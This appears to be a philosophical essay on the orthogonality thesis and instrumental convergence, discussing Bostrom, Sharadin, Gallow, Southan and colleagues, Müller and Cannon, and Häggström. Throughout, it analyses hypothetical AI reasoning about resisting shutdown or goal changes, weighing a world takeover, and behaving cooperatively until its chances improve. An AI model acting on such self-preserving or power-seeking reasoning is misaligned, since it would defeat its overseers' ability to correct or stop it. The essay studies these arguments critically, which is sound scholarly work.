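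If this applies to Clippy, then Clippy has no moral reason to spare us, but not because its reasons come only from its goals. Someone who accepts the only-goals claim would say that Clippy has no reason to spare us because doing so would not serve its goal, and that a different goal could give it one. On Graff's view, even a machine devoted to human welfare would have no moral reasons. Everyone else would still have excellent reasons to switch Clippy off, just as people have reasons to build a dam although the river has no reason to stay within its banks.

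Graff also asks whether AI systems without moral reasons could be "functionally moral", that is, respond to the morally important features of a situation. This is closer to what Yudkowsky means by a nice AI. Yudkowsky's argument works as well for kindness as for paperclips, provided that we could say how to be kind to someone if the aliens were paying for that instead. A machine could work out which policy would treat people kindly and carry it out without thinking that kindness was good. Graff doubts that we can trust AI systems to do this across many kinds of situation, because seeing what matters morally is a skill that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Graff allows, however, that it may be feasible in limited domains.

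## Do agents have reasons to seek resources and keep their goals, or only a tendency to?

Someone who has no idea whether there are reasons for Clippy to do anything might still feel able to predict that it would try to get steel and energy, and that it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goal. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would apparently do much the same. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, perhaps we can predict that it will pursue things that are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis.

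### From drives to reasons

Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental values: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has an "instrumental reason" to survive even if it doesn't care about survival as such. Resources are useful because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and an agent with self-replicating spacecraft could begin colonising the universe by launching just one. He allows that expansion might take too many resources for an agent without such technology, and that a latecomer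 might find that its rivals had already taken everything.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier described similar patterns as "basic drives". *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant tendencies, not conscious urges, but that some people objected to the word "drive" because it suggests desire. Bostrom also dislikes the word, because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so helps most of them avoid trouble. He writes about instrumental values and instrumental reasons instead, but "instrumental reason" can mean either a norm or a prediction.

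Bostrom seems to use both meanings when he explains why this way of predicting behaviour works better for more intelligent agents. He writes that such an agent is more likely to recognise "the true instrumental reasons for its actions", and so to act in ways that make it likelier to achieve its goals. Talk of recognising true reasons sounds normative, because an agent can recognise a reason only if the reason is already there, and a true reason contrasts with one that the agent merely thinks it has, like the petrol drinker's reason to drink. But the sentence ends with a prediction about how the agent will act, and to reach that prediction Bostrom relies on a version of the bridge premise for instrumental reasons.

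Philosophers dispute both steps of that premise, recognition and motivation, when the reasons are moral. Here both steps are almost trivial if a "true instrumental reason" is just a fact about what would serve the agent's goal. An agent that is more intelligent in Bostrom's sense will be better at discovering such facts, and it needs no new motive to act on them because it already has the goal. We can therefore restate his sentence without the word "reason" by saying that a more intelligent agent is better at finding out what would serve its goal, and so is more likely to do it. This prediction is just as strong, and someone who accepts it can still deny that anything counts in favour of making paperclips.

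### What does it take to promote a goal?

Sharadin, writing in 2024, keeps the word "reason" and asks whether the reasons exist. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows.

1. There is an instrumental reason for an agent to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
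3. So almost whatever its goals are, there is an instrumental reason for it to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first premise and says almost everyone does. This is true if an "instrumental reason" means whatever an agent's goals recommend. But if it means a consideration that really counts in favour of the action, the premise amounts to the goals-suffice claim, which Parfit rejects and Schroeder defends. Joseph Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, also denies that having a goal provides a reason, though he thinks having a worthwhile goal can affect our reasons.

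The second premise sounds plausible. An agent can use energy directly or trade the surplus for something else it needs, and it is hard to think of a goal this wouldn't help with. Philosophers have used arguments of this form before, usually to reach more optimistic conclusions. Sharadin mentions a common reading of Immanuel Kant, on which beings with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls similarly argued that people would want certain basic goods whatever their idea of a good life, and used this to defend principles of justice. Bostrom's conclusion is more pessimistic partly because the machine he imagines might be too powerful to need anyone's help.

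Sharadin thinks the danger is too serious for us to rely on a feeling about what promotes what, so he looks for a definition. The most popular kind is about probability. Let *G* be a goal and φ an action:

φ promotes *G* if and only if pr(*G* | the agent does φ) > *B*

Here pr(*G* | the agent does φ) is the probability of achieving the goal if the agent takes the action, and *B* is the baseline. Opening an umbrella promotes your goal of staying dry if it makes you more likely to stay dry than you would be at the baseline. But philosophers have struggled to say what the baseline is.

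Schroeder suggests comparing the action with doing nothing. Sharadin replies with the example of Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will certainly get it unless he does something further, such as emailing to ask how things are going. Doing nothing obviously promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make him more likely to get the job than he would be if he did nothing.

Stephen Finlay suggests judging whether an action promotes a goal by comparing what happens if the agent performs it with what happens if the agent doesn't. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to the chair or the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he didn't write to the chair, he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair guarantees that he gets the job, but on Finlay's test it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

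Another option is to compare the probability just after the action with the probability just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, but he might publish sporadically or not at all.

| Artie's plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 |
| Never publish | .02 | .001 |

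Before he chooses, his probability of getting tenure is the average of the last column, weighted by how likely he is to adopt each plan:

.88 × .95 + .1 × .75 + .02 × .001 ≈ .911

If Artie starts publishing sporadically, his chance of getting tenure falls to .75. On the before-and-after baseline, sporadic publication therefore works against his getting tenure. Sharadin finds this absurd, because .75 is far better than the .001 chance Artie would have if he published nothing. His chance falls only because he was already so likely to do something better, such as publish regularly.

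### Rather than what?

Sharadin's solution, developed with Finnur Dellsén, uses no single baseline. An action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal of tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. When we don't name the alternative, listeners infer it from context.

This changes what we can conclude about reasons, as Sharadin shows with the example of a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people rather than poison, so he has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. This conclusion is frightening only if we leave out "rather than poison". With those words included, it should worry us only if we expect Brett to face that choice.

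Sharadin argues that the same is true of resources. For almost any goal, acquiring extreme levels of resources is better than acquiring none. But this is dangerous only if the machine has to choose between those two options, and we could make that unlikely by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. Sharadin rejects the much more worrying claim that extreme levels are better than moderate levels for almost any goal. If he wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar, and a million million dollars would defeat the goal of being middle class.

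Sharadin also considers a definition of promotion that doesn't mention probability. On this definition, a goal represents the world as being a certain way, and an action promotes the goal by making the world fit that representation better. If someone wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, the world fits her goal better when she has counted 99 per cent of them than when she has counted half. An action can promote even an impossible goal, such as achieving nothing. Nobody can raise the probability of achieving nothing, since that would itself be an achievement, but someone who fails at everything else gets closer to it.

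Having more resources doesn't by itself make the world fit most goals better. If someone's goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, becoming rich leaves just as many grains uncounted. Wealth might make a complete count more likely by giving her more time for it. Sharadin accepts this, but points out that the argument then depends on probabilities again, and therefore on comparisons between actions.

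Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, like calculating digits of pi, for which more always seems to be better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. He adds that having vast resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life trying to get them. Trying to acquire extreme levels of resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and it can fail more disastrously. He concludes that, on either definition of promotion, arguments from instrumental convergence give us no reason to be scared.

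### Choosing without a theory of promotion

Artie doesn't need a theory of promotion to choose a publishing plan. If tenure is all he cares about, he will publish regularly, because he can see that .95 is greater than .75 and .75 is greater than .001. A machine that picks whichever option has the highest expected goal-achievement likewise needs no baseline and, like Clippy, no view about what counts in favour of its choice. If every philosophical account of promotion failed, it would be awkward to claim that the machine has a reason to seize the world's steel, but the machine would be no less likely to seize it.

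The argument that Sharadin attacks would have been a poor basis for prediction even if it had succeeded. Its conclusion is only that there is *an* instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources, and there could be stronger instrumental reasons to do something else. Sharadin himself thinks that any reasons for extreme acquisition would probably be very weak. To predict that a maximiser will acquire extreme levels of resources, we need to know that doing so beats every available alternative, including moderate acquisition.

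His points about gum and the risks of pursuit are relevant here because they concern what would serve the machine's goal, though how much they help depends on the goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can run a quiet factory that is certain to produce a billion paperclips. It could instead try to take over the world's industry. If the takeover succeeded, it would yield a trillion paperclips, but if it failed, people would destroy the machine before it made any. If the takeover has one chance in ten of working, the expected number of paperclips is a hundred billion, so the machine will try it even though it will probably fail. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected number is only a hundred million, and the machine will keep running its factory. So the risk of failure that Sharadin mentions can stop a machine with an open-ended goal from attempting a takeover, but only if the risk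 is very high. The machine might also do best to run the factory quietly until its chances improved. Bostrom has this possibility in mind when he warns that a cooperative machine could turn sinister as soon as its situation changed.

Easy goals may also be less safe than they look. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it might use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but a machine with no other goal would continue as long as checking added any. The stick of gum seems to be an exception because Sharadin wants it right now, which leaves no time for elaborate plans. A machine that accepted a 99 per cent chance of success would also stop, but partly because of how it makes decisions,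 not only because of what its goal is.

### What would an agent with random desires choose?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks directly what an ideally rational agent would choose, without talking about promotion. In defining convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would be valuable to have. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Whether getting rich would have serious drawbacks for a superintelligence depends on what it wants, so anyone who replies that the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about what it wants.

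In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the same paper, Gallow sets out the mathematics with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Suppose the world could turn out in a finite number of ways. Let *D*(*W*) be how well world *W* would satisfy Sia's desires, and P_A(*W*) the probability of *W* if she performs act *A*. The expected utility of *A* is the sum of P_A(*W*) × *D*(*W*) over all the worlds, and Sia picks the act with the greatest expected utility.

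Since we are supposed to know nothing about Sia's desires, Gallow treats them as a random draw. We don't expect her to like any one world more than another, and we think her liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it. We also learn nothing about how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others. It follows that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, such as conquering the planet and dancing the Macarena, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

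With three or more acts, Sia can still be more likely to choose some than others. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, and another has an equal chance of leading to any of four worlds. Sia will probably like some of the four and dislike others, so their values will partly cancel out. If her liking for each world follows the same bell curve, the spread in the uncertain act's value will be half as wide as the certain act's, since √(4 × ¼²) = ½. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either her favourite or her least favourite. Gallow concludes that Sia will be biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be slight. In one example with three acts, her chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

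Nothing here favours seeking resources in particular. Inventing new technology may well leave more to chance than not inventing it. We also can't rule out any act, provided that the description of each possible world includes what Sia does. With three acts available, each has at least a one in four chance of being chosen, and with four, at least one in eight.

Sia also tends to choose options that lead to more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. This looks a little like a desire for power, but Gallow warns against treating it as a desire to survive. Suppose instead that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that she gets the same choice again each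 time she survives. Other things being equal, her bias towards having more choices makes her more likely to play.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objects that these models contain nothing like the acts on Bostrom's list. The commenter proposes a world described by a thousand numbers, in which an agent acts for a million steps. At each step the agent can change one number by 0.01, but if it spends its first step on better technology, it can change one by 0.1 at each later step. The commenter thinks that for most desires the *best* plan is likely to begin with better technology, and that this is what matters, even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. Gallow replies that there may be more plans that begin by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The commenter then removes both effects by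 making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of options the same.

The commenter is right that comparing pairs of plans doesn't answer the question about first steps. But in the simplified world, the answer depends on how Sia's "random" desires are distributed, and the commenter concedes that this matters somewhat. If her liking for each possible history is independent of her liking for every other, then every complete plan is equally likely to be the best, and plans that begin with better technology have no advantage. Those plans do have an advantage if she likes similar worlds to a similar degree, because the bigger nudges that technology allows then take her to the region she likes sooner.

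Paperclip maximisers have orderly desires. They rank a world with 1,001 paperclips slightly above a world with 1,000, and so on for every higher number. Desires sampled at random, as Gallow samples them, would hardly ever follow this pattern. So Gallow's results show that we can't predict that an agent will seek resources if we know nothing about what it wants, but they don't make it less likely that a machine with an orderly, open-ended goal would seek them. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

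*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses decision theory and is a little more favourable to Bostrom. It concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents would seek power, but that the claim may not help us predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, since an agent that could do almost anything could achieve its goal whatever it was. The finding also fits Bostrom's emphasis on a superintelligence without serious rivals.

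### Gandhi and the murder pill

Keeping one's goals is the item on Bostrom's list with the most support. Yudkowsky usually illustrates it with a case in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he knows that he would kill if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone to be murdered. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a machine that wanted something else, because fewer paperclips would result.

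Gandhi is a slightly misleading example, because he has an excellent normative reason to refuse the pill: people would die if he took it. Suppose instead that a murderer who loves killing refuses a pill that would make him gentle, because he foresees that he would kill fewer people. There is a very strong normative reason for him to take the pill, but he refuses it from the same kind of motive as Gandhi. The argument predicts that both men will keep their goals, whether or not they ought to.

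Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might delete part of its goal to save memory if that part would almost never make a difference. It might already want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, as some people do when they decide to have a child. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible, but pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing that makes her want to press the left one again. If she refused to let her desires change, she would never press the left button. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the goal it has now, which supports the idea that agents judge such changes by their present goals.

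In Gallow's model, an agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, at least in simple cases. Suppose Sia will later choose between *A* and *B*, and will certainly choose *B* if she changes her desires now. If she keeps them, she can have whichever she likes better. So she is comparing one world in which she changes her desires with the better of two worlds in which she doesn't. If her liking for each world is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, the world in which she changes is the best of the three with probability 1/3, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

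### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Defenders of instrumental convergence appeal only to means-rationality, since they want their thesis to cover agents with foolish or terrible ends. But an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by giving up a goal, because it hasn't failed to take the required means before it gives up the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

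In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer has the goal, so when she doesn't paint, she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has.

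One critic objects that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at something it wants now, if it will no longer want it when the failure happens. The critic answers that Marian is means-irrational because she doesn't take the necessary means, not because she will fail, which can happen to rational people through bad luck.

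The critic seems to be right about Marian, even on the wide-scope reading of the instrumental norm, which *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* supports. Someone who drops a goal all at once can satisfy the wide-scope requirement. But Marian keeps her goal until the night, so throughout the first day she intends to paint the wall, knows that she must press the button to do so, and doesn't intend to press it, which is the combination the requirement rules out. The timing argument therefore works for an agent that just stops having a goal, but not for one that knowingly lets a goal lapse later.

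An agent may also be irrational over two days without being irrational at any one moment. *Rational Powers in Action III* treats an extended action, such as baking a cake, as an end to which instrumental reasoning applies, and points out that not everything a person does while baking is a means to baking the cake. A baker can take a phone call without being irrational, but if she keeps taking calls until the shops shut, she may have pursued her end badly even though no particular call was the mistake.

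### Permission and prediction

Even if Southan and colleagues are right that rationality never requires an agent to keep its goals, agents may still keep them. A thirsty man with a glass of water would be perfectly coherent whether he drank it or suddenly stopped wanting a drink, but we would expect him to drink it.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* tries to refute the claim that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because this makes it better at achieving them. That claim is partly a prediction, but the paper's argument is about what means-rationality requires. The argument would refute the prediction if our only ground for expecting agents to keep their goals were that rationality required it and that superintelligent agents would do whatever rationality required. But Gandhi refuses the pill because he foresees what would happen if he took it and doesn't want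 that to happen, not because he wants to comply with a requirement.

Critics in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* put this in terms of how an agent evaluates the future. Let *V*_t(*s*_t) be the value of the state of the world at time *t*, judged by the goal the agent will have then, and let *V*_t0(*s*_t) be the value of the same state, judged by the goal the agent has now. An agent could try to maximise the expected total of either one.

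- Judging by present goals: E[Σ *V*_t0(*s*_t)]
- Judging by the goals it will have at each time: E[Σ *V*_t(*s*_t)]

Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make ten a day for ten days. Today it can also turn itself into a machine that wants cakes, in which case it would finish today's paperclips and then bake ten cakes a day for the remaining nine days. If it judges these options by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth only 10, so it will keep the goal. If it judges each day's output by the goal it has that day, both options are worth 100, and it has no preference. An agent that judges in this second way isn't attached to its goals, but one critic points out that it would behave very oddly, because it would immediately rewrite itself to have an extremely easy goal if it could.

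An agent that looks only at the immediate future might also not protect its goals. If a machine would produce ten paperclips today whether it kept its goal or changed it, and it doesn't care about tomorrow, it might as well change. Critics suggested that the timing argument applies only to such short-sighted agents. Southan replied that this misunderstands the argument, which shows only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational and doesn't predict what any agent will do. Southan agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually instrumentally rational.

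This reply saves the argument but makes it much less relevant to safety. An engineer wants to know whether a machine will resist having its goal changed, not whether rationality requires it to. To change the prediction that it will resist, the authors would need to show that capable machines might not evaluate the future by their present goals. Southan raises this possibility, suggesting that an agent could take its present goal into account and still treat as irrelevant any failures that happen after it has lost the goal. Another critic objects that such an agent hardly has a goal at all, like someone who says her goal is to finish a report but doesn't care whether she will abandon it tomorrow. Southan uses "goal" more broadly, for anything an agent intends to bring about for its own sake, and points out that a superintelligence might not care about things the way people do.

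We could settle this by stipulating what it means to have a goal, but then the prediction would apply only to machines that have goals in that sense. One of the critics offers a better basis for the prediction. People will probably build machines that judge the future by their present values, because humans are roughly like that, nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't, and current AI systems already seem to be a bit like that. In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan finds this plausible, but notes that it covers fewer possible agents and needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom would have liked, since they wanted a claim about any likely superintelligence, however alien. The critic's argument applies only to the machines that people are likely to build, though those are the machines whose goals somebody might one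 day need to change.

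## Müller and Cannon against Häggström: would a superintelligence reject a bad goal?

A sufficiently intelligent machine might notice that its goal was bad and give it up. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) point out that humans sometimes revise their goals in this way and ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. They use the question to attack what they consider the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

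### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about *general intelligence*, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, which a superintelligence would have to a far greater degree. Premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid, because its conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

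General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of a superintelligent machine's intelligence. Müller and Cannon think the machine would need the other parts to escape human control.

We could try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. They reason that a person who grew up with the goal of counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and change it, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too.

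Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would threaten humanity's existence if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but knows nothing about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagines a more dangerous chess machine, which realises that it would play better with more computing power, and eventually that its safest course might be to seize the world's energy supplies or kill everyone. Such a machine would have gone beyond the "frame" of chess, the range of things it treats as relevant to its task. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could widen its frame this far would not also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

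Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But their argument requires the general to ask whether the war is worth winning, and she can keep redefining her problem without asking that, while still judging her choices by whether they help win the war.

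In another of their examples, an adult playing chess with a young child lets the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. When Müller and Cannon later discussed the article online, one reader replied that a different parent might play to win, to teach the child that the world is a hard place. Both adults consider more than the game itself, but they reach different goals.

### What AlphaGo+++ could think

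Müller and Cannon find the standard view arbitrary. To show why, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. On the standard view, they say, only four of these thoughts are accessible to the machine. The table paraphrases some of the fourteen and separates facts that would help the machine plan from further judgements about what matters.

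| Thought | On which list? | Useful fact | Further judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't win if I am turned off | Accessible | Being off prevents winning | None |
| I should kill all humans, since this would improve my chances | Accessible | Killing them improves its chances | It should kill them |
| Stabbing people hurts them, so I should avoid it | Inaccessible | Stabbing hurts people | It should avoid hurting them |
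| Some things matter more than my winning at Go | Inaccessible | Many people believe this and act on it | They are right |

The distinction between useful facts and further judgements isn't arbitrary, but some of the thoughts contain both. A machine that didn't know stabbing hurts would be bad at predicting what people do when it threatens them. But if Yudkowsky is right that Clippy could work by asking only factual questions, AlphaGo+++ doesn't need to think that it *should* kill anyone. We can easily imagine it having that thought only because "should" there can mean "would win more games by", whereas in the thought about stabbing, "should" has its ordinary moral sense.

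The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply that moral judgements are inaccessible to an agent. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon said that, as they interpret the thesis, an agent can't even consider whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Dung likewise argues that the thesis is about the independence of intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anybody else and still not care what it morally ought to do.

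Another reader used a thought experiment to try to show what it would be like to care only about Go. In it, you know that someone has locked up everyone in the world, including your children, and put you in a simulation where nobody else is conscious. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, but if black wins, everyone will be tortured forever. You would happily bribe the simulated person playing black, make sure nobody could switch you off, and laugh at the suggestion that something else mattered more than the game.

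The story makes it easier to see that a mind could think about nothing but Go without being stupid. But you would have an excellent normative reason to care about the game in the story, and AlphaGo+++ has no such reason to care about Go. So the story can't show that a very intelligent mind could care about Go without such a reason, which is what Müller and Cannon doubt.

### Four ways reflection might fail

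They consider four ways a generally intelligent agent might keep pursuing a bad goal:

- it can't reflect on its goals
- it can, but doesn't
- it reflects on them, but never revises them
- it revises them, but doesn't act on the revised goals

Müller and Cannon reject all four suggestions because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can give up a goal, but to refute the orthogonality thesis they would have to show that it can't keep a bad one. Human behavior doesn't support that conclusion, since, as one reader pointed out, generally intelligent people have steadily pursued aims as different as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, reaching Nirvana and exterminating entire peoples.

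"Revising a goal" can also mean either concluding that the goal is bad or no longer having it. A smoker can conclude that she should quit and still want a cigarette as much as ever. If revising a goal means only reaching a conclusion, humans' ability to do it is a fair reason to expect that a superintelligence could too. But losing the old motive takes more than cognitive ability, so we can't assume that a better thinker will be better at it.

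Perhaps Müller and Cannon mean that a superintelligence would *probably* give up a bad goal. That would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis but still reassuring. The evidence for it would be how humans change, but humans start out with many conflicting desires. According to one reader, ethical reasoning means weighing some of these desires against others, and it can't create a new desire from nothing. A man raised to count sand might stop because he is lonely or bored, or because he only did it to please his parents. A machine with a single final goal wouldn't have these other motives.

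Dung suggests that the human counterparts of a machine's final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't lose through reflection. This comparison is only partly convincing. A hunger striker still gets hungry but refuses to eat because of her political beliefs. The drive for food is hard to remove, but it doesn't control everything a person does, whereas the goal of making paperclips controls everything the paperclip maximiser does.

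### "Any goal is as good as any other"

Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's remark that artificial minds could have goals as bizarre as counting grains of sand. They take this to mean that goals can vary widely among intelligent agents and that "any goal is as good as any other". The first claim is about motivation. The second is normative and doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can have a goal whether or not the goal is good.

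The normative claim becomes important later in their article, when they consider relativism as a way to rescue the standard argument. If no goal were better than any other, an agent would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, so even a generally intelligent machine could keep any goal it had. But people who warn about extinction would then have to admit that it is bad only according to their own ethics, and that they couldn't discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it. Müller and Cannon complain that nobody has openly stated or justified the assumption of relativism.

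The standard argument doesn't need the assumption that all goals are equally good. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon asked whether someone can accept both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis, and one of their readers did. This reader granted that a paperclip-making AI could work out that making paperclips is morally wrong, and asked how knowing this would change its behavior. The reader was asking for the missing link between a normative reason and a motive.

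### Moral insight without moral motivation

Müller and Cannon recognise that an AI might see that it shouldn't pursue its goals and still lack the motivation to do anything else. They accept that someone could add this to the standard argument as a premise, but they think it raises three difficult questions: whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, whether a superintelligent AI could have no motivation, and whether it would be an existential risk if it had none.

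The question about moral insight is the right one to ask, because the others are about a machine with no motivation at all. Such a machine might well be harmless, but nobody defending the standard argument has it in mind. An agent that lacks *moral* motivation may still have plenty of other motivation. AlphaGo+++, for example, would be strongly motivated to win at Go.

Müller and Cannon also say that anyone who adds the premise no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This is true of the thesis as they interpret it, on which intelligence has nothing to do with the ability to reflect on goals. A machine with moral insight has reflected on its goals, so it would be a counterexample. But such a machine fits Bostrom's thesis, because a superintelligence that knows it shouldn't turn people into paperclips, but does it anyway, clearly combines high intelligence with a bad final goal.

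Their suggestion is partly right. The argument for existential risk requires only that some dangerous goals be compatible with superintelligence, not that nearly every goal be. As Dung notes, the full thesis may be a stronger claim than that. But a lack of moral motivation doesn't by itself give a superintelligence a dangerous goal. If every superintelligence, for some reason unconnected with morality, wanted only to prove theorems using very little electricity, they would all lack moral motivation without being dangerous.

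### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence in both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. He also thinks it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because he understands an AI's goal as what the AI acts to achieve. He says that how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question and may depend on its design, but he thinks it would rarely revise that goal.

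Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead to more paperclips if it had that goal from now on, and the answer is nearly always its present one.

This is the usual argument that agents will protect their goals, which Häggström applies to an agent that is wondering whether its goal is any good. The argument also predicts exceptions. He imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximiser rewrites its own goal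 because it calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips.

All of this reasoning serves to produce paperclips, even the reasoning that leads the machine to stop caring about them. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, and he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

Moral reasoning can be useful to an agent that doesn't care about morality, so it isn't a counterexample. If a philosophy journal paid its contributors in paperclips, a paperclip maximiser would want to write excellent philosophy, which would require judging ethical arguments well. A machine could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence by outperforming humans at every intellectual task, and use all of these abilities to make paperclips. This weakens the charge that the standard argument uses "intelligence"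 in two senses. The charge would still hold if general intelligence included a disposition to be guided by one's moral conclusions, but a machine doesn't need that disposition to escape human control.

### Is it false that killing everyone has negative utility?

Häggström then returns to AlphaGo+++ and the ten thoughts supposedly inaccessible to it. He distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All ten thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because humans can consider them.

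Strong accessibility is different, because a more intelligent agent can find it harder to reach a false conclusion, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström argues that for an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility. The thought is therefore false from the agent's standpoint, and the agent rejects it because it is intelligent.

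This seems right about how the machine scores its options, but Müller and Cannon were making a different claim. They explained in the online discussion that when they wrote about maximal overall utility, in another of the fourteen thoughts, they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in terms of pleasure and pain. If "utility" has that meaning here too, whether killing everyone has negative utility doesn't depend on who is considering the question or how the machine scores that option.

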